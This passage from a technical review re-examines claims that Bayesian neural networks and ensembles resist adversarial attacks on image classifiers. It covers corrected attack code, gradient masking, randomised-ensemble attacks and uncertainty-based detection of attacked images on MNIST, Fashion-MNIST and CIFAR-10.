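| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 20.88 | 10.54 | 42.64 | 2.47 | 0.51 | 4.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 9.18 | 6.17 | 24.12 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 5.81 | 5.96 | 16.39 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 4.43 | 6.26 | 12.78 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 4.05 | 6.47 | 11.20 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |

Manchingal and colleagues enlarged every MNIST image to 224 × 224 pixels, so an attacker who works on the enlarged digit can change 50,176 pixels instead of 784. Their radii, which are much smaller than the standard 0.3, are therefore not comparable with those in other MNIST experiments.

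Under FGSM, the Laplace-bridge network scores higher than the epistemic network at every radius on MNIST and lower at every radius on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.03 on MNIST, the Laplace-bridge network scores 80.51% and the epistemic network 35.04%. At radius 0.02 on CIFAR-10, they score 6.17% and 24.12%, respectively. Testing on only one dataset would have suggested a clear ranking that the other dataset contradicts.

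On each dataset, the ordinary network was harder to fool with FGSM than one of the two models meant to handle uncertainty, at least at some radii. It beat the epistemic network on MNIST at radii of 0.01 and above, and the Laplace-bridge network on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 0.02.

PGD removes most of these differences. On CIFAR-10, it reduces all three models' accuracy to below 1% at radii of 0.02 and above, and 0.02 is still smaller than the standard radius. On MNIST at 0.02, the Laplace-bridge network's accuracy is 97.15% under FGSM but 33.67% under PGD, so FGSM overstated its robust accuracy by at least 63 percentage points.

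What might decide the order under FGSM, if not the type of model? Confidence on clean images is a plausible candidate. Manchingal and colleagues report each model's average entropy on clean test images, and low entropy means high confidence. Here it is next to accuracy under FGSM at 0.02:

| Model | MNIST, clean entropy | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, clean entropy | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
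| Laplace-bridge | 0.001 | 97.15% | 0.191 | 6.17% |
| Random-set | 0.010 | 91.90% | 0.088 | 61.67% |
| Epistemic | 0.022 | 51.51% | 0.126 | 24.12% |
| Ordinary | 0.023 | 72.62% | 0.114 | 9.18% |

On both datasets, the most confident model was also the most accurate under attack. Ranking the models by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy under FGSM, except that the epistemic and ordinary networks swap places. The Laplace-bridge network ranked first of the four on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10, both in confidence and in accuracy under attack.

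Four models are too few to prove much, and the pattern has two possible explanations. A confident model may have a wide margin that a small step can't cross, or rounding may have spoiled its gradient. The large drop under PGD shows that a wide margin can't fully explain the Laplace-bridge network's result on MNIST. Attacking rescaled logits would show how much of the remaining apparent robustness is real.

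On MNIST, the epistemic network is less accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM but more accurate under random noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, it classified 97.81% of the digits correctly, compared with 93.40% for the ordinary network. FGSM at 0.02, a tenth of that size, reduced its accuracy to 51.51%.

### A model with no gradient

The random-set network had the best results at the larger radii. The effect that Manchingal and colleagues use to explain these results can also occur in a Bayesian network or an ensemble.

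For ten classes, the network has 30 outputs, one for each class and one for each of 20 sets of easily confused classes. Each output is a belief between 0 and 1 that the true class is in that set. The model uses these beliefs to calculate a mass for each set, which is the belief assigned to the set as a whole and not to any smaller part of it. It then divides each set's mass equally among the set's members to get a probability for each class. If {A} has a mass of 0.5, {A, B} has 0.4 and {C} has 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

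Manchingal and colleagues measured accuracy using these class probabilities but attacked the model through its training loss, which adds up the errors of all 30 outputs and penalties for invalid masses. The attack therefore followed the gradient of that loss rather than the gradient of the prediction it was meant to change.

Accuracy under attack barely depended on the radius. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.23% at a radius of 0.005, 59.98% at 0.01 and 59.97% at each of the four larger radii. Under FGSM, it stayed between 60% and 64%. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the network makes confident, correct predictions whose loss and gradient are zero, so "the input image does not get perturbed".

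If that is right, the 59.97% is the share of test images for which PGD had no gradient, not a measure of robustness. PGD would have returned those 5,997 of the 10,000 images unchanged, so the network classified them as it had before. The network classified 9,353 clean images correctly, and the attack fooled it on the other 3,356 of these by a radius of 0.02. The attack therefore succeeded on every image it could change, as it did with the ordinary network.

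The gradient vanishes completely only if the outputs round to exactly 0 or 1, or if the software cuts them off near the ends of the range. High confidence alone is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the network gives a CIFAR-10 horse a belief of 0.99992. The gradient of the loss with respect to that output's score is then about −0.00008, which is tiny, but FGSM would still take a full step.

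Manchingal's thesis gives the same zero-gradient explanation but draws a different conclusion, that the network classifies the images correctly "despite perturbations to the input image". The explanation and the conclusion can't both be true of the same images, because a zero gradient produces no perturbation.

An attacker could get around the problem by taking the gradient of the scores before the network squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. An even simpler attack would be to give the random-set network the CIFAR-10 images that PGD had produced against the ordinary network. This was an obvious attack to try, because PGD had reduced the ordinary network to 0% accuracy and the two networks share most of their architecture.

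### Ten small steps

The PGD attack in these tables was fairly weak. It took ten steps of 1/255 each, starting from the original image, so no pixel could move by more than 10/255, or about 0.039. The PGD results for 0.04 and 0.05 therefore don't test those radii, and FGSM at 0.05 could change a pixel by more than PGD could.

Since the attack never reaches either limit, it should produce the same images at 0.04 and 0.05, and accuracy should be identical. It is for all four models on CIFAR-10, and for the ordinary and Laplace-bridge networks on MNIST. The random-set network differs by a trivial five images in 10,000, but the epistemic network falls from 3.78% to 0.93%, a difference of 285 images. Its random index could explain some of that. Otherwise, the attack must have run with settings other than those listed.

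In four of the 48 comparisons, PGD did less damage than FGSM. All four are on MNIST, three at a radius of 0.005 and one at 0.01, and the gaps are below 0.7 percentage points. The step size could explain these results without gradient masking, which can also cause them. At a radius of 0.005, a PGD step of 0.0039 covers most of the allowed distance. A pixel that moves up twice reaches the limit, and if its gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it back to 0.0011, whereas FGSM would have moved it by the full 0.005.

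Even a weak PGD attack brought the three models close to zero on CIFAR-10, so these caveats do not improve those results. They matter more on MNIST, where the Laplace-bridge network's lead over the epistemic network at 0.03 had shrunk to 16.35% against 9.94%. A stronger attack could close or reverse that gap.

### Ensembles made of Bayesian networks

The two approaches can also be combined by building an ensemble of Bayesian networks. Gal and Smith tried this on photographs of cats and dogs. They compared one network that uses Concrete dropout, a version of dropout that learns its own dropout rate, with an ensemble of five such networks. They attacked both with a single step of radius 0.2.

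The experiments measured how well disagreement between the sampled predictions separated attacked images from clean ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the single network scored just over 0.6 and the ensemble about 0.75. Adding random starts to dropout therefore helped detect this attack, but the experiments did not measure how many images either model classified correctly.

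*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests only variational Bayesian networks. It uses several attacks, including 50-step PGD and a stronger version taken from Feng and colleagues, and compares different ways of training the networks on attacked images. Because it includes no ensemble, it can't show whether one trained the same way would have done as well.

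## What happened when the experiments were run again

Most of the favourable results for Bayesian networks come from teams that wrote both the model and the attack, so a mistake in the attack would have looked like robustness. Feng and colleagues checked the published code behind three such results, two on accuracy under attack and one on detecting attacked images by the network's uncertainty. They corrected the mistakes they found and ran the attacks again, then trained and attacked Bayesian networks of their own. They found no meaningful robustness in either the corrected experiments or their own.

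### The 2020 networks under a corrected attack

Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 that FGSM and PGD hardly affected their Bayesian networks on MNIST. With corrected attacks, Feng and colleagues got very different figures for accuracy under attack:

| Network and attack | Reported in 2020 | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
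| Variational, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The code had three faults of the kinds explained above. It followed the mean of the members' loss gradients instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, and it applied the softmax twice. The networks' logits were also so large that many gradients rounded to zero. Feng and colleagues fixed the first two faults and divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. They then tested the attacked images on the network with its original logits.

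The table shows only the combined effect of these corrections, but the zero gradients probably account for most of the change in the HMC result. In the re-run, the HMC networks classified 95.89% of clean images correctly, so the original 96.0% under FGSM is about what such a network would score with no attack. Random noise of the same size had lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. If FGSM had moved every pixel by 0.1, even in badly chosen directions, it should have done roughly as much harm as this noise. It seems to have done none, so it most likely left most of the images unchanged.

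The variational network still had 51.45% accuracy under FGSM after the code was fixed, but only 0.07% under 40 steps of PGD. A team that had repaired every fault but tested only with FGSM would still have thought this network fairly robust.

### A change of radius

The two sets of figures are also hard to compare because they use different radii. Carbone and colleagues used 0.1, as did the later journal article by Bortolussi and colleagues. Feng and colleagues used the standard 0.3, which is also the default in their printed attack code, and ran PGD for 40 steps instead of 15.

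The mismatch in radius matters less than it seems for the HMC network. A zero gradient produces a zero step at any radius, so the original attack would probably have left accuracy near 96% at 0.3 as well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the original attack was broken.

Low accuracy under the corrected attack at 0.3 is much weaker evidence about how robust these networks are at 0.1. It puts no upper limit on robust accuracy at 0.1, because an attack at 0.3 can make changes that an attack at 0.1 can't. Running the corrected attack on the same networks at 0.1 would settle the question without any new training.

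Feng and colleagues tested smaller radii on their own networks. They varied the variance of the prior, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the length of training, and plotted the highest and lowest accuracy at each radius. The Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones at these smaller radii. Bayesian training is therefore unlikely to give much general protection at a radius of 0.1, though the particular networks from 2020 could still be exceptions.

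Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the mean of gradients in the code for a method of training Bayesian networks with certified robustness, published by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021). With these errors, an HMC network appeared to keep 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the only radius compared. Feng and colleagues put the corrected figure at around 6%. They may have taken that figure from their own HMC network, which scored 6.73% at the same radius, so this might not be a re-run of the same model either.

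### A network trained with an extra penalty

The other accuracy claim comes from Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*. They trained a Bayesian network with a penalty to limit how much each layer can amplify a small change in its input. In principle this should make the network harder to attack, whether or not averaging helps.

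Feng and colleagues found that the attack in this code used the gradient of one randomly drawn member, although the model averages several. It also applied the softmax twice.

The PGD step size was also wrong. The printed code sets it to 100,000, although each pixel may change by less than 1. With a step that large, every pixel with a non-zero gradient jumps to one end of its allowed range, and the next step can only leave it there or move it to the other end. PGD is supposed to approach a harmful image gradually, but this version could only try images in which nearly every pixel had changed by the maximum amount. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the radius.

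They ran both versions of the attack on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. They used attack radii of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, and 0.3, the standard value.

| Radius and attack | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16, PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3, FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3, PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

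Both columns here use the same radius, so the corrections alone explain the drop. At a radius of 0.3, the faulty FGSM overstated accuracy under attack by a factor of almost three.

Even the faulty PGD left only 11.38% accuracy at the smaller radius, so the network never looked robust in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues could still claim only an improvement over the same network without the penalty. Feng and colleagues write that the penalty brought no significant gain in either setting, but their table has no row for the network without it. The table also covers only MNIST, while Zhang and colleagues had reported results on CIFAR as well.

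### A new test of four Bayesian methods

Feng and colleagues trained their own networks with four methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last is a newer method that keeps the functions the networks compute close to a prior over functions, instead of keeping the weights close to a prior over weights.

The experiments used a small four-layer convolutional network and the much deeper ResNet-18. They applied FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the standard radii. To compute each gradient, the attacker drew ten sets of weights from the posterior and used the loss of their averaged prediction. The model then classified the attacked image by averaging the predictions from 100 sets.

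With the small network, all the methods had about 99% accuracy on clean MNIST images and 92% to 93% on Fashion-MNIST. Under attack, they had the following accuracy in per cent:

| Small network | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44 | 0.57 | 32.79 | 6.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19 | 0.52 | 18.45 | 5.37 |
| Variational | 2.60 | 0.64 | 13.95 | 5.50 |
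| Function-space variational | 41.94 | 0.60 | 23.93 | 5.45 |
| Ordinary | 37.18 | 1.10 | 34.73 | 8.02 |

PGD broke every network. The ordinary one actually had the highest accuracy under PGD on both datasets, by margins too small to matter.

The results for ResNet-18 are similar, again in per cent:

| ResNet-18 | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
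|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | 7.58 | 4.40 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Variational | 2.07 | 0.36 | 16.86 | 4.32 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational | 6.45 | 0.39 | 28.23 | 4.60 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary | 3.64 | 0.39 | 11.12 | 4.64 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

Two entries are omitted because the published ResNet-18 results for dropout on MNIST appear to be miscopied from the small network's row, with a slipped decimal point. The clean and FGSM accuracies are exactly the same in both rows, and the PGD figure is 5.20 for ResNet-18 and 0.52 for the small network.

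The FGSM results alone would have supported contradictory conclusions. With the small network on Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network beat all four Bayesian methods. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods beat the ordinary network, and the function-space method did so by 20 percentage points. Under PGD, however, the largest Bayesian advantage on CIFAR-10 was about half a percentage point.

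Architecture changed the FGSM results as much as method did. On MNIST, the ordinary small network scored 37.18% under FGSM and the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 3.64%, though PGD reduced both to about 1% or less. The gap was larger with variational inference. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, corrected FGSM left 51.45% accuracy in the re-run of the 2020 experiment and 2.60% in the new small network, while PGD left both below 1%. The 49-point difference under FGSM is larger than any difference between methods in these tables.

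Feng and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks, because PGD had already broken every network. That is reasonable for a negative result, since a stronger attack could only lower the figures. They didn't try to reduce the remaining few per cent to zero, but they believe it is possible.

### Short simulations and no ensembles

The HMC results need the most caution. Because the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, Feng and colleagues call the robustness of larger ones an open question. (The layer sizes they list for the small network add up to more than 400,000 weights, so either the figure is loose or HMC ran on a smaller version.)

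The length of the simulation may matter more than the size of the network. The HMC run in the appendix used 10,000 MNIST images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 simulation steps per sample. Izmailov and colleagues used far more computation per sample, so this chain may have explored only a small part of the posterior.

It isn't clear which results this description covers. Feng and colleagues say the setup it describes gave about 96% accuracy on clean images, which fits the re-run of the 2020 experiment but not the 99.26% they list for HMC in the new test.

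The same doubt applies to the favourable results. Carbone and colleagues used ten to twenty steps per sample in their HMC runs. If short chains make HMC a poor test of the theory, that is true whether or not the network appears to resist the attack. Feng and colleagues also say they dispute only the experiments that seemed to confirm the theorem about vanishing gradients in the limit of infinite data, not the theorem itself.

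Feng and colleagues didn't test a deep ensemble, so their tables can't show how one would compare with the Bayesian networks under the same attack. They give error bars for the ordinary networks, so they presumably trained several of each and could have made a deep ensemble without extra training by averaging those networks' predictions.

Some earlier claims also cannot be checked by running the original code again. Feng and colleagues note that Pang and colleagues, who tested Bayesian networks on traffic signs and satellite images, released no code. Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues (2021), who reported a marginal improvement from variational inference in two larger architectures, did not release code either.

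Earlier work had partly anticipated the negative result. Däubener and colleagues wrote in 2020 that attackers had already succeeded against Bayesian networks by approximating the gradient with several posterior samples. Feng and colleagues credit the first negative evidence to a doctoral thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (Blaas, 2021). Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and observed no difference in robustness. Carbone and colleagues had obtained their most favourable results with the same datasets and inference method. Two teams have therefore independently failed to find the HMC advantage.

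A restrictive prior, rather than averaging, may also explain some of a Bayesian network's robustness. Blaas and Roberts (2021) varied the prior of a variational network with three fully connected layers. A narrow prior kept the weights small, which limited how fast the output could change with the input. This made the network more robust but prevented it from fitting the data. A wide prior had the opposite effects.

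### The original team's later figures

Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors don't seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is a revised set of experiments in the February 2024 version of the article by Bortolussi and colleagues, which doesn't cite the re-evaluation. Both papers came out in 2024, which may explain the omission.

On MNIST, at the same radius of 0.1, the revised accuracy under PGD is 86.4% for HMC, down from 97.0% in 2020, and 50.8% for variational inference, down from 93.8%.

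The team also changed the networks when they reran the experiments. For HMC, they used larger simulation steps and kept fewer samples, and they published the new experiments with separate code. The drop therefore can't be attributed to a better attack alone.

Feng and colleagues corrected the 2020 figures but not the 2024 ones, so no one has directly refuted the claim that an HMC network keeps 86.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.1. There are good reasons to doubt it. The attack still followed the mean of the members' loss gradients, and neither Blaas nor Feng and colleagues found an HMC advantage in their own networks. Testing the figure would require attacking the 2024 networks with the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss and with rescaled logits.

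### Ensembles that pick one member at random

A separate re-evaluation concerns randomised ensembles, which pick one member at random for each image and use only its answer, rather than averaging the predictions of all members. Each prediction therefore takes no more computation than a single network would. Pinot and colleagues (2020) argued from game theory that such a classifier can be more robust than any fixed one, and reported gains of about 15 percentage points over a single network trained on attacked images.

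*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual version of PGD is the wrong attack for a randomized ensemble. It raises the members' expected loss, but an attacker wants to lower the expected accuracy, which is the probability of picking a member that answers correctly. The two goals can require opposite changes to the input.

Suppose a model picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. Their weights on two inputs are (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and both give the image a score of 0.3, where a positive score is correct. The radius is 0.1. By symmetry, the gradient of the expected loss points equally along both inputs, so the attack lowers both by 0.1. Each score falls by only 0.1, because the effects of the two inputs partly cancel:

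| Change to the inputs | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 100% |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 100% |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.585 | 50% |

Lowering both inputs gives the highest mean loss within the radius but causes no errors. Changing them in opposite directions gives a smaller mean loss but makes the first classifier wrong, so the model is wrong half the time. FGSM and PGD each lower both inputs, and more steps wouldn't help because PGD has already reached the highest mean loss.

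Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, this kind of PGD is always equivalent to attacking some other linear classifier, which may not belong to the ensemble. It can therefore miss a harmful change. This failure doesn't depend on rounding errors or coding mistakes.

The alternative attack, called ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with those the model uses most often. For each member, it estimates the nearest point where its classification would change, and adjusts the current change to the image just enough to reach that point. It keeps the adjustment only if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. For deep networks, ARC repeats this in small steps and treats each network as linear around the current image. When the members are linear and all classify the image correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find a harmful change if one exists.

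Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs of networks with the method of Pinot and colleagues. The first network trains on images attacked in the usual way, and the second trains on images made to fool the first. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Architecture | Single network, PGD | Randomised pair, PGD | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
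| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

For every architecture, the pair looked 9 to 15 points better than the single network under PGD but was 3 to 6 points worse under ARC. The same reversal occurred on three other datasets, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The pair did best under ARC when it always used the first network, which means not using an ensemble.

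A standard check for weak attacks also failed here. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest loss. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%, so the more thorough search did less damage. The linear example shows how this can happen, since the change that gives the highest loss there is harmless.

These results don't apply directly to deep ensembles. If the two classifiers in the example averaged their probabilities, the change that fools the first classifier would leave an average of 0.57 for the true class, so the ensemble would still classify the input correctly. The results do apply to a Bayesian network that makes each prediction with a single new sample of its weights, because it is a randomised ensemble with a very large number of members.

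Making the members more different can hide the problem further. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a randomised ensemble from three networks that another team had trained so that an attack on one would rarely fool the others. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images made against the other two. At 8/255, the ensemble had 43.36% accuracy under PGD, about the same as a single ResNet-20 trained on attacked images, but only 14.88% under ARC.

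## Whether uncertainty gives the attack away

Accuracy under attack counts uncertain and confident errors equally, which may undervalue models built to represent uncertainty. Suppose out of 100 attacked images, network A misclassifies 40, all confidently, while network B misclassifies 80 but flags 75 of them as uncertain. B has the lower accuracy, but if a person checks the flagged images, only five of its errors go uncaught. Li and Gal suggested, based on their early entropy curves, that uncertainty could identify attacked images, and several other teams tested the idea. A model that flags every image catches every attack but is useless, so a fair test must also count false alarms on clean images.

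### Disagreement between dropout samples

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the answers varied. If ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from pass i and ȳ is the mean over all T passes, their score is

U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢ · ŷᵢ − ȳ · ȳ

This is the variance of the probabilities across the passes, summed over the classes. It is zero whenever all the passes give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are evenly split between classes. Two passes that both give (0.5, 0.5) score 0, while one that gives (0.99, 0.01) and one that gives (0.01, 0.99) together score 0.48.

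A second score measured how close an image's features in the network's last hidden layer were to those of training images in the predicted class. A logistic regression combined the two scores into a detector. Feinman and colleagues rated the detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked image higher than a random unattacked one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The unattacked images included some with random noise, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging everything unusual.

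Those averages hide a failure of the uncertainty score. For each attack, Feinman and colleagues also counted how often the attacked image had a higher uncertainty score than the original:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative, continued well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |

The last two rows use the same attack and differ only in when it stops. On CIFAR-10, the longer version made the network more certain than before on almost every image. The combined detector still had an AUC of 95.4% on these images, probably because the feature score detected them.

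Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout score on its own. On MNIST it detected 96% of the images made with FGSM and another simple attack, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. They also used their own iterative attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. When this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the score detected 75% of its images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

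An attacker who knows about the detector can do much better. Carlini and Wagner drew several dropout networks, held them fixed and looked for a change to the input that made them all give the same wrong answer, which removes the disagreement that the score measures. They minimised the networks' average loss for the wrong class, which suits an attack meant to make every network wrong in the same way.

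The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes. On MNIST, the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to where people start to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the change grew about fivefold but was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten they examined that was "not completely broken". Feng and colleagues describe it simply as broken, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but a little harsh for MNIST.

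### More Bayesian networks, one attack

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) compared four Bayesian networks on MNIST. The first used Monte Carlo dropout, the second used Bayes by Backprop, the third allowed correlations between weights, and the fourth updated its distribution over weights with each training example.

Rawat and colleagues used a well-designed FGSM attack that followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, estimated from 100 samples. As the radius grew, accuracy fell quickly, while entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of members that predict a class other than the most common one) rose. Images made against a separate ordinary network had the same effect. They concluded that uncertainty could form the basis of a detector.

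Rawat and colleagues didn't build a detector, however, or count false alarms, and FGSM was their only attack. Random noise raised the networks' uncertainty in much the same way. They took this as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the training data. The noise result also means that a detector based on uncertainty could reject noisy images that the network classifies correctly. The network with the sharpest rise in uncertainty under attack was also very confident about some images of pure noise, so its uncertainty didn't reliably grow with distance from real digits.

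### Cats, dogs and three faults in the code

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which kind of uncertainty should reveal an attack. The prediction for a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy but low mutual information, because the members all split their probability between the two digits in a similar way. A detector based on mutual information should therefore raise fewer false alarms than one based on entropy. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance score of Feinman and colleagues is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why the score worked.

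They tested the distinction between entropy and mutual information by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training set, and mutual information peaked on these images. Blending the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produces a plausible digit between the two. Entropy rose on these blends, but mutual information stayed roughly constant.

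Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because it is one part of that entropy. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore forces both scores down.

The main test used photographs of cats and dogs and a ResNet-50 with dropout before its final layer. At a radius of 10/255, mutual information had an AUC of 0.71 against an iterative attack, while entropy had 0.07. The attack had made the network unusually confident, so a detector that flagged the images with the lowest entropy would score 0.93. Against FGSM, mutual information scored only 0.53, and 0.49 on the images where the attack succeeded.

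Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. One was that it ran the batch normalisation layers in training mode while processing clean, noisy and attacked images separately, so the batch statistics could have helped to distinguish the groups.

The second fault was that the code clipped the noisy images, which counted as unattacked, to the range from 0 to 1, although their pixel values were on a scale of 255 brightness levels. This erased most of their content and made them look alike, and the network had very low mutual information on them. A detector that can't tell attacked images from clean ones at all would still get an AUC of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 if half the unattacked images were noisy ones that always scored below the attacked images. That is higher than any AUC Smith and Gal reported for mutual information.

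The third fault, a second softmax in the attack, probably mattered least, because it hardly affects sign-based attacks on a two-class model.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting uncertain images worked no better than rejecting images at random, and that mutual information had no advantage over entropy. With 40 attack steps instead of ten, rejection made accuracy worse. Because the gradients were shrinking during this attack, they also tried attacking the network with dropout switched off and then spending 40 steps lowering the full model's uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector. They measured accuracy after rejection instead of AUC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the original AUC of 0.71.

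### Selective accuracy and its limits

Feng and colleagues measure selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images that remain after the model has rejected the most uncertain ones. Their test set is half clean and half attacked images. They raise the rejection rate from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point and average the selective accuracy over these rates. A good detector rejects attacked images first, so its accuracy rises as it rejects more.

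The best and worst possible averages are easy to derive if the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly. Let r be the share of images rejected. A perfect detector removes only attacked images until none are left, so its accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r) up to r = 0.5 and 1 after that. The average is

∫₀^0.5 0.5/(1 − r) dr + 0.5 = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ≈ 84.7%

A completely fooled detector removes the clean images first. Its accuracy is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) up to r = 0.5 and 0 after that, which gives

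∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) dr = 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 15.3%

Random rejection gives 50%. Feng and colleagues state the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if accuracy changed in a straight line between r = 0 and r = 0.5. It doesn't, because each rejection also shrinks the set of images that remain. After rejecting a quarter of the images, the perfect detector has reached 0.5/0.75 = 66.7%, not 75%. (Averaging over their 100 separate rejection rates instead of integrating gives 84.4% and 15.6%.)

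These were their results, using entropy as the uncertainty score, at the standard radii. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used the small network and CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18:

| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD, then lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST, variational | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
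| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

The attack in the last column has two stages. The first 40 steps make the model misclassify the image. The next 40 start from that result and lower the entropy while staying within the radius around the original image. Since the prediction is usually wrong by then, lowering the entropy tends to raise the model's confidence in the wrong class.

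With dropout on CIFAR-10, the average is 76.97% under FGSM, which suggests a useful detector. Under PGD it drops to 22.85%, far below the 50% expected from random rejection, because the model is now less certain about clean images than about attacked ones. The extra stage lowers the average only slightly further, to 19.73%, so most of the drop comes from plain PGD, which doesn't target uncertainty.

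The FGSM column also overstates detection, because the networks still classify some attacked images correctly. The dropout network on CIFAR-10 got 94.12% of clean images and 26.45% of FGSM images right, which is 60.3% of the mixture. Random rejection would therefore score 60.3%, not 50%. Rejecting every error first would score c + c ln(1/c), where c is the share of the mixture classified correctly, or 90.8% here. The network actually scored 76.97%, roughly halfway between the two. Three FGSM scores exceed 84.7%, the maximum when c is 50%, which is possible only because some attacks failed.

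HMC is an exception to Feng and colleagues' statement that all methods fail. On MNIST it still scored 60.16% under the two-stage attack, which is better than random rejection. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.30%, worse than random rejection but well above the other methods. They say elsewhere that HMC was the most robust by this measure, which fits the idea that a closer approximation to the posterior gives better uncertainty estimates. However, the 60.16% is only an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it. They needed a transferred starting point to break the cats-and-dogs network completely, and they don't report trying one against HMC.

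### Why one step leaves a trace

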